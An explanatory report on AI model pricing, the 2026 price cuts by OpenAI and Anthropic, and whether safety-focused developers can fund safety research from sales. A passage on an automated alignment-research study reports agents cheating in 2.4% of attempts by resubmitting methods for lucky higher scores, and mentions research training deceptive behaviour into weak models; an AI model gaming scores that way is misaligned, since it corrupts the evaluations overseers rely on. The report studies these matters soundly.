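# Price competition and whether safety-focused AI developers can fund safety work and stay at the frontier

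## How AI models are sold, and what a safety-focused developer is

An AI developer normally earns money by renting out its models. A customer sends text, a picture or a folder of computer code to a model running in a data centre, gets back an answer, and pays by the amount of text or by the month. A few developers, Anthropic most openly, say they are in this business to make advanced AI less dangerous, and that sales pay for the research this takes. If a rival sells something nearly as good for far less, the developer must cut its price or lose the customer. If it loses enough revenue either way, it has nothing left for safety research or for training the next model.

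### Who sells the use of a model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the market as a supply chain with the developers at the top. Some developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their leading models closed, meaning they do not release the parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that make up the model. Customers reach a closed model through the developer's own service or through a cloud platform (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) that has a deal with the developer. According to Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*, the company runs the service itself on some cloud platforms, and customers are billed through the cloud company's marketplace. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the service and sends its own invoice.

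Other developers publish their models' parameters, so any company with suitable chips can host these open-weight models and sell their use. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI work this way. Demirer and colleagues counted 27companies selling model use in early 2025 and 90 by late that year. Most of them hosted open-weight models, and in some cases more than twenty sold the same one. A host pays for chips, electricity and engineers, but usually not for training, which the developer has already paid for. Hosts of the same model can compete only on things like price, speed and reliability, which pushes prices down, occasionally to zero. Prices for closed models stay higher and steadier.

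Customers can also become competitors. *Anthropic*, Sacra's profile for investors, notes that the coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

Last in the chain come aggregators, of which OpenRouter is the largest. An aggregator gives a software developer one account and one technical connection to hundreds of models, and can send each request to whichever seller is cheapest or fastest at that moment. OpenRouter takes a fee of 5.5% when a customer buys credit. Its main importance here is that it makes switching easy, and that it publishes usage figures which economists can study. (Those figures need some care. People who sign up to a service for comparing and switching models probably mind the price more than the average corporate buyer does.)

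### Tokens and subscriptions

Sellers measure the use of an AI model in tokens, each of which is a short word or part of a longer one, and they set prices in dollars per million tokens. A customer's bill depends on three kinds of token.

Fresh input is text that the model has not processed before, such as a question, a contract or a program's files. Output is the text the model writes. It costs several times as much per token as fresh input because the model processes a whole prompt in a single pass but needs another pass for each token it writes. A cache read is text that the model has already processed and the seller has stored for reuse. Sellers charge far less for it than for fresh input, a tenth as much on most of Anthropic's models and as little as a fortieth on the newest. Storing the text initially costs slightly more than fresh input.

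Cache reads can lower a bill a great deal, above all for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent fixing a bug may call the model dozens of times, and each call includes the whole history of the job so far. In an example from Anthropic, an hour of coding with its Claude Opus 5.5 model uses 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. The input costs 20 cents, the output 30 cents and running the session 8 cents, for a total of 58 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the input costs just under 5 cents and the total falls by about a quarter, to about 43 cents, at the same list price. Anthropic also halves the price for work that can wait and negotiates discounts with some customers. A list price therefore gives only a rough idea of what people pay.

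The other way of paying is a subscription, a fixed monthly fee for use up to some limit. Claude Pro, Anthropic's basic paid plan, costs $20 a month, and plans with higher limits cost up to $200. The fee stays the same however much a customer uses the model, but the cost of serving that customer rises with use. A customer who asks three questions a week is very profitable, while one who uses the full allowance every day may cost more than the fee brings in. Contracts with large companies often combine the two methods, charging a fee per employee plus a metered rate for tokens.

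A developer's exposure to price cuts depends partly on how much of its revenue comes from metered use. According to Sacra, metered use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%, so a fall in token prices affects most of the company's revenue. OpenAI has a larger consumer business, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, and has begun testing advertising on its free and cheapest plans.

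### How a developer can have a high margin and lose money

Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes an enormous amount of computing before the model earns anything. The training cost is the same whether ten people use the model or a hundred million do, but the cost of serving it rises with use because every request takes a little computing.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and the training of new models. The two can differ widely. For example, suppose a developer spent $2 billion last year training a model. This year it earns $10 billion from customers' use of the model and spends $3 billion serving them, so its gross margin is 70%, which is high by the standards of most industries. In the same year it spends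 $6 billion training a bigger successor and $2 billion on staff and other expenses. Its total costs are therefore $11 billion, and its operating margin is minus 10%.

This is not obviously a bad business. The model on sale has earned back its training cost more than three times over, and the loss comes from paying for the next one. But a developer that wants to stay at the frontier can't skip the next model, so the loss is real and someone has to cover it. An outsider can infer very little from a 70% gross margin alone about whether money is left for safety work.

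Two other figures in discussions of Anthropic's finances are easily mistaken for these margins. One is net loss, which includes changes in the value of a company's debts and other financing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Most of the gap arose because the company's valuation rose, which increased the recorded value of its convertible debt (loans that lenders can exchange for shares). The other figure is compute efficiency, an Anthropic measure that divides revenue by all spending on computing. Because that spending includes training as well as serving, Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

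Pricing power is the ability to charge more than cost without losing most customers to a cheaper rival. When sellers offer nearly identical products, competition tends to push the price down towards the cost of serving one more request. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can survive at that price, but a company that trains its own models can't, because those sales contribute nothing to the cost of training. A frontier developer therefore needs enough pricing power to keep its prices well above serving cost year after year.

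### Why a fall in price need not be a squeeze

Prices of AI models have fallen steeply, but a price cut does not necessarily reduce profits, because costs may have fallen too.

Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens that cost $3 to serve. If better chips and software halve the serving cost to $1.50 and the developer cuts its price to $5, its gross margin stays at 70%. If instead a rival forces the price down to $5 while serving still costs $3, the gross margin drops to 40%. Customers would see the same price cut in both cases, but only the second squeezes the developer's margin.

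Even in the case that looks harmless, the price cut reduces what each million tokens leaves for training, research and salaries from $7 to $3.50, a drop that the percentage margin doesn't show. A developer with the same training bill now has to sell twice as many tokens to pay it, or three and a half times as many in the squeeze, where only $2 is left. How much more customers buy when prices fall is therefore as important as the margin.

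A margin can shrink because costs rose, even if no rival cut its prices. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to the company, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the main causes were $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher rates than it pays under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Competition may also have contributed, but the loss alone is not evidence of that.

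### What makes a developer safety-focused

In this report, a safety-focused developer is a company that builds advanced AI and gives reducing AI's dangers as a main reason for existing. The definition rests on stated purpose because people dispute whether such companies behave more safely than others, and whether they continue to when money is tight. A definition that required good behaviour would settle that dispute in advance. Because a company can easily qualify by stating this purpose, the label is not meant as praise.

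Anthropic most easily fits the description of a safety-focused developer. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and its stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its sale of shares to the public, says this means directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. A board that gave up half its profit for safety and one that gave up almost none could both claim to be balancing these. The company partly concedes this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which says the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

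The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to fill that gap. Its five trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of share that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust may not be a strong check. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust's choice of directors gives some support to the second conclusion. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), its picks in October 2026 were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, all known chiefly as business executives,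 and a fourth seat was vacant.

Outside investors now also have a larger claim on Anthropic, which priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raises about $79 billion for the company before fees.

OpenAI also meets the definition, though less clearly than Anthropic does. Its 2018 charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits everyone, and lists long-term safety among its commitments. This makes safety more a condition of the mission than the mission itself. OpenAI still qualifies because of the charter and because a reorganisation in October 2025 left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

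Google DeepMind is not a safety-focused developer in this sense, although it has a long record of safety research. It is a unit of Google, a profitable company that exists for other reasons and could pay for safety research out of advertising even if its Gemini models earned nothing. It is a useful comparison because it is a frontier developer whose safety work does not have to be funded by selling models. Google also trains and serves its models on its own chips, which can make serving cheaper. It has ties to Anthropic that few rivals have, as an investor, one of its largest suppliers of computing, and a cloud platform that sells Claude next to Gemini.

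Safe Superintelligence counts as a safety-focused developer, although it has had nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build safe superintelligence. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes a company with one goal and one planned product, valued at $32 billion in 2025 despite having no revenue. By late August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and still had not unveiled a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), though there were rumours of a first model. It shows that a developer can pay for years of work without selling anything as long as investors are patient, but such investors presumably expect large sales eventually.

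Moonshot AI and DeepSeek come into the question as competitors that hold prices down. They are not safety-focused developers in this sense.

### What counts as safety work

In this report, safety work means alignment research, interpretability research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards and policy work. Alignment research is work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, and on detecting when they don't. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, rather than only what it writes. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer applies to a model in use. For example, Sacra describes Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with different safeguards,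 and Anthropic restricts Mythos to trusted programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Policy work means helping to shape laws and standards on AI risk, and excludes lobbying for things like a cheaper electricity connection.

The boundary between safety work and ordinary product work is blurry. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer in some respects and also sells better. Research on instruction-following counts as safety work, but spending on it is weak evidence that a company is giving anything up for safety, because a developer with no interest in safety would pay for much of it anyway.

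Some of the cost of safety is lost revenue rather than spending. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or its commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Not all of those breaches concern safety, but where they do, enforcing the rules means turning away paying customers.

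## The argument that safety work needs frontier revenue

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published before it had much to sell, the company argued that very powerful AI could arrive within about a decade, that nobody knows how to train such systems to behave well reliably, and that researchers will learn more from experiments than from theory. Many of these experiments need large models, so some organisation that puts safety first has to build them. The essay doesn't name sales as the way to pay for this. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research for most of a year, with almost no revenue, before offering it to the public.

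Commercial success enters the argument in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses in training to describe how it wants Claude to behave. *Claude's Constitution* calls commercial success "central to our mission" because it allows the company to do research on frontier models and gives it more influence on policy and industry norms. It describes the whole strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It presents this as the best course in a world where competition is unavoidable, and concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

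Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, also describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose. The company wrote that it wants to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because the company wanted to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal business. That may be right, but a company selling shares has an obvious reason to write this way, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do.

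### The five premises

None of these texts sets the argument out in steps. With the gaps filled, it needs five premises:

1. Important safety research needs frontier models, much computing and skilled staff.
2. Selling frontier models is the main way to pay for that research.
3. A lead in capability or reputation lets the developer charge enough above cost, even when rivals undercut it.
4. The developer spends part of the surplus on safety, and keeps doing so under pressure.
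5. A commercially successful developer moves rivals and governments towards safer practice.

Premise 1 comes from the 2023 essay, and premises 2 and 5 come from the constitution. Premise 4 rests on the company's stated purpose and legal form, neither of which specifies an amount. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor whom Ortutay interviewed, expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly.

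Premise 3 is mostly inferred, because the constitution explains what commercial success is good for but assumes that a company can achieve it. The argument fails without this premise, since a developer that sells at cost has no surplus to spend.

Premise 3 is also in tension with the reason for making the argument. Anthropic's bet makes sense only if others would build powerful AI anyway, and the rivals who could do that are also the ones best placed to undercut Anthropic on price. The argument therefore works only if competitors are strong enough to continue without Anthropic but unable to take away its margin. This is possible, since customers might pay a lot for a lead of a few months or trust one company more than another. But it requires more specific conditions than the constitution's two sentences on commercial success suggest.

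Andy Matuschak wrote in notes on the 2023 essay that it was unpersuasive on AI risk, partly because it doesn't discuss incentives. Matuschak expected the founders, funders and employees all to face enormous pressure to go faster, which is a worry about premise 4. Matuschak also asked why other developers would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work, a worry about premise 5.

### Paying for research and influencing others

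Premises 1 to 4 form one justification, that sales pay for research that would otherwise not happen. Premise 5 is a second justification, that a successful company has influence that a small laboratory or a charity would lack. Anthropic's defenders often give both at once, but either can be wrong even if the other is right.

A developer could earn a large surplus, spend a tenth of it on alignment research and make real progress, while its rivals ignore its practices and governments ignore its advice. In that case, premises 1 to 4 would hold and premise 5 would fail. The research may still be worth doing if it makes the developer's own models safer or if others use the results later.

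Suppose that price competition has eliminated the surplus. The developer still has millions of customers, and investors cover its losses. Officials drafting a law ask its staff how to test for dangerous capabilities, and two rivals copy its testing rules because their own corporate customers have begun to ask for them. Premise 3 is then false, and sales no longer fund the research, but the second justification still holds. Premise 5 rests on whether people take the company seriously, which may depend more on its size and the quality of its models than on its profits.

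A developer's ability to fund safety work and its influence on other developers are partly linked. A developer that can't pay for its next model will fall behind the frontier and probably lose its influence later. And a developer that did no safety work would have no safety practices for others to copy.

*Two Anthropics*, an essay by the commentator Dubach, similarly separates the claim that safety-minded developers have to be at the frontier from the claim that, once there, they lead rivals to raise their standards. Dubach thinks the first claim is holding up well but the second is under strain, and tells investors they can bet on the company and against the thesis. The opposite bet is harder to justify, because Anthropic would be unlikely to influence the industry for long after failing as a business.

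### Which research needs a frontier model

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 why safety research needs large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on capable models. One is debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also need to know how methods and properties change as models grow, because the worry is about future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from the large models themselves.

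According to a footnote, the company thought it had to build the models itself because it believed that interpretability and much training research require both looking at a model's inner workings and freely changing its training. Paying for access through a developer's ordinary service does not let researchers do either.

The footnote's argument is weaker now than in 2023, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have since published the parameters of large models. A researcher with enough chips can retrain such a model and study its internals without anyone's permission. The essay itself also described useful research on small models, which are safer and cheaper for some experiments. For example, Anthropic planned to deliberately train deceptive behaviour into models too weak to do harm, so that it could study how the behaviour arises, and said it had no plans to do this with models capable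 of serious harm.

The best recent evidence on premise 1 comes from a study done largely at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do one kind of alignment research by themselves, fixing known failures. They picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). For each failure, they had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix the problem in a small open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

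Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. Agents could read each other's results and build on them. The rules forbade training the small model on answers from a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

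The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model passed 60% of a test before training and 80% after, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. That mean falls to zero if any test shows no gain, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one test. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

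On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to think and no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

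The low cost of this work is a problem for premise 1. An agent used about $4 of Claude an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus chip rental, which a university department could afford. The agents did need a frontier model, but a researcher can rent one by the hour. So this kind of work requires somebody to build frontier models and sell access to them, but that developer doesn't have to be safety-focused.

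Another experiment in the same study did need Anthropic's help, because it used a model that only the company had. This was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. The researchers asked a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment is also closer to the problem that people in the field worry about most, whether today's models can help align stronger successors.

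The agents also depended on somebody having already described each failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues point out that no such tests exist for failures that are new, or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have studied, and that these could still become dangerous in a stronger model. Other failures may show up only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment takes days too. Safety research is therefore cheap largely when people already know what they are looking for. Premise 1 is strongest when applied to the search for unknown problems in the newest models.

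Automating research could also make access to the best models more important. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If the quality of safety research comes to depend on the quality of the model doing it, the company with the best model will have the best automated researcher, and outsiders will be able to use only the models it chooses to sell. Anthropic already restricts Mythos to trusted programmes. It also warned in the prospectus that misaligned behaviour by models used inside the company could undermine their research, so having the best automated researcher is an advantage only if the company can trust it.

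The argument may not require a developer to lead the frontier. The concern in the 2023 essay was that safety researchers would have to work with systems "far behind the frontier", and a model in second or third place isn't far behind. The company wrote that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which suggests it was then trying not to advance the public frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and later released models that the company itself described as advancing the frontier.

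Premise 1 doesn't require a developer to be in the lead, whatever the leaders said. The pressure to be first comes from premise 3, because a developer with the second-best model may have to charge less for it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to build better ones. That is a commercial reason to race, and it demands much more of a developer than the research does.

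### What safety research costs

Premise 2 would be easy to test if developers published what they spend on safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to separate safety research from the rest. Any company that tried to separate it would have to decide whether work on things like instruction-following counts as safety research. Outsiders have mostly relied on pledges and occasional remarks.

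OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on aligning AI much smarter than people and promised the team 20% of the computing it had secured to that date, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, after the team had broken up, that the team never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's total computing would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge was based on what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and it has bought far more since.

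Without published budgets, the cost of safety work can still be estimated roughly, starting with staff. At $150 an hour, the rate in the automated research study, a full-time researcher costs about $300,000 a year. Frontier developers pay some people several times that, so this estimate assumes $1 million per researcher, including overheads. At that rate, 300 researchers cost $300 million a year.

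Computing could cost much more. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's summary of the prospectus (2026), computing and infrastructure took 48% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. If safety research used 5% of that, it would have cost about $390 million. At 20%, the share OpenAI once pledged, it would have cost nearly $1.6 billion. Both shares are illustrative, and the true one could be lower than either. So whether safety research needs frontier revenue depends mainly on how much computing it uses, which is the figure outsiders find hardest to check.

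### Who else could pay

Charities are the obvious alternative to frontier revenue. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety. In February 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research and said it could spend more if the applications were good enough. By Mowshowitz's figure, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $40 million is about a quarter of 1% of that quarter's revenue. It would not pay for training a frontier model, but it is a lot of money for the cheap kind of research. At $4 an hour, it would buy ten million hours of an automated researcher's time, not counting chip rental.

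Charity might soon have far more to give, but that money would also come indirectly from frontier revenue. According to Ortutay, a "public benefit" fund is to receive at least 5% of Anthropic's stock, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Dubach puts the company's valuation in February 2026 at $380 billion, which would make a 5% stake worth $19 billion. If only a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be nearly fifty times Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, though the fund could spend the money on malaria or schools instead. The shares are worth that much only because buyers expect Anthropic to earn a lot in the future.

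Governments can also fund safety work. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. It tests developers' models, in some cases before release, and in July 2025 it launched a programme with £15 million for alignment research done elsewhere. It doesn't train frontier models, so it depends on developers' cooperation for research that needs inside access. But a government, unlike a charity, could legally require developers to give independent researchers access to unreleased models. Much of the research under premise 1 would then no longer require the researchers' own employer to sell anything.

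Building frontier models looks much harder for a government now than it did in 2023. That year, Anthropic wrote that training the largest systems still cost far less than scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. By that measure, a public laboratory at the frontier was affordable. But the collider cost about $5 billion to build, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A public laboratory wouldn't need all of that, because it would have no customers to serve, but it would still have to pay for training runs that are getting more expensive each year and persuade a finance ministry to keep funding them.

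The largest alternative source of funding is a parent company's profits. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, most of it from businesses such as search advertising. Roughly one day's profit would pay for the 300 researchers in the example above. Google DeepMind is therefore a counterexample to the idea that only sales of frontier models can fund safety research at the frontier. But a start-up can't easily copy this arrangement, because it has no hugely profitable business to draw on. If it sells itself to a company that has one, the buyer decides how much safety research to do.

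Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a developer that has operated without sales. At its launch in June 2024, its founders said its business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. The $7 billion it had raised by late August 2026 would pay for the 300 researchers for more than twenty years, but it is less than Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

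Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the headline sums in this comparison overstate the difference in what is left for research, because larger developers use much of their computing to serve customers and need large teams of engineers and salespeople. This is a good point against premise 2, since a developer has to build products, support customers and buy chips to earn revenue. Dubach makes a related complaint that Anthropic has become a frontier company with a research function, and that the research now works under the company's constraints.

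Safe Superintelligence is an uncertain example because it works largely in secret. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $7 billion has gone to safety work or how close its models are to the frontier. Most developers also couldn't follow its strategy, because few people without the reputation of its founder, Ilya Sutskever, could raise billions with no product and no date for one. Sutskever also said in the same interview that the plan to release nothing before superintelligence might change.

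### What investors are buying

Safe Superintelligence suggests a more general objection to premise 2. Perhaps investors, rather than sales, have always paid for safety research at Anthropic too.

Every safety paper from Anthropic's early years depended on investors' money. The company raised $124 million in 2021, when it had nothing to sell. Huxiu puts its 2023 revenue at only $41 million, and in 2025 computing alone still cost 160% of revenue.

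Customers have probably now paid for more of Anthropic's work than investors have. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so it has used a net total of only about $10 billion of its investors' money. It took in about $21 billion in revenue from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. The comparison is rough, because a growing company can receive cash before it does the work and can owe bills it hasn't yet paid.

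The better answer to the objection is that investors who had seen revenue projections were buying a share of future sales. Dubach describes investor presentations that projected $26 billion for 2026 and $70 billion for 2028. If anything, the safety mission made that share less attractive to some investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock.

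A few early backers probably did care about safety for its own sake. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's 2021 round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he wanted to give away most of his fortune, led the next round, of $580 million. Together the two rounds make up about 0.5% of the money Anthropic has raised. This suggests that such investors can provide enough money to start a frontier developer but not enough to keep it at the frontier.

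Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, but they also supply its computing and sell Claude, so they can earn something from the company even if the shares do badly. Those earnings still depend on customers, because in the long run Anthropic can pay for the computing only if people buy its products.

So investors' capital is mostly an advance on revenue. This weakens premise 2 a little, because the research can happen even if the revenue never arrives. If investors put in $50 billion in the hope of profits that never come, they lose their money, but whatever safety research it funded has still been done. A developer could operate for quite a few years on money from investors who turn out to be wrong.

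Investors decide what to pay for a stake in an AI developer today by guessing its margins several years ahead. If they became convinced that rivals would push the price of frontier models down to the cost of serving them, they would stop funding new training runs at once, even if the developer's sales were still growing. A company with no sales, like Safe Superintelligence, would lose funding soonest, since it has no other income.

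## How far AI model prices have fallen, and why

Between late June and the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut what they charge for a long coding job by roughly half to three quarters. Cuts that large could invalidate premise 3, the claim that a leading developer can charge well above cost even when rivals undercut it. Whether they did depends on how much of the price drop came from lower costs.

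### The price cuts of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell a range of models, from large and expensive to small and cheap. Anthropic's are called Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were, from largest to smallest, Sol, Terra and Luna, and GPT-6 added Astra, which is larger than Sol. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. Prices up to September come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), and later prices come from the two companies' price lists.

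| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
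| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |
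| By December | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| By December | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the model below it, and OpenAI challenged it on price. *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* (降噪NoNoise, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the price war, reports that OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.6 repeatedly compared Sol with Fable 5, both on test scores and on the tokens, time and money each needed for the same task. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July. Fifteen days later Anthropic released Opus 5, which it advertised as close to Fable 5, its best model, at half the price.

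OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% on 30 July but kept Sol's price unchanged until a promotion in August. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 to $3 for input and $15 for output on 1 September, but on 10 August it cancelled the increase and made the introductory price permanent (Anthropic, 2026).

Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's prices for input and output, but its cache reads cost 75% less. Two days later, GPT-6 Astra matched its input and output prices, but Astra's cache reads cost four times as much. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 models within hours of each other. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud on performance. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which halved the price of cache reads again.

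By December the two price lists had largely converged. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol cost the same on all three measures. So do Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, but Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for longer ones. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ only in the price of cache reads, which is twice as high for Astra.

### What one job costs

Suppose an agent uses 50 million tokens of cache reads, 1 million of fresh input and 0.2 million of output on a large programming job. The cache reads could come from 500 model calls with an average history of 100,000 tokens. At June prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, the cache reads cost 50 × $0.50 = $25, the fresh input $5 and the output 0.2 × $30 = $6, for a total of $36.

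| Model | Cache reads | Fresh input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $25.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 | $36.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $9.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $35.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $18.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $70.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $12.50 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $32.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $26.00 |
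| GPT-6 Astra | $50.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $70.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $20.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $36.00 |

Cache reads make up 98% of the tokens in this job, so they account for most of the bill even though each one is cheap. Between June and the end of September, the Sol bill fell by $27, and $20 of that came from cheaper cache reads. If OpenAI had cut only the input and output prices, the job would still cost $29, whereas cutting only the cache price would have brought it down to $16. The bill also fell by more than half between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although their input and output prices were the same.

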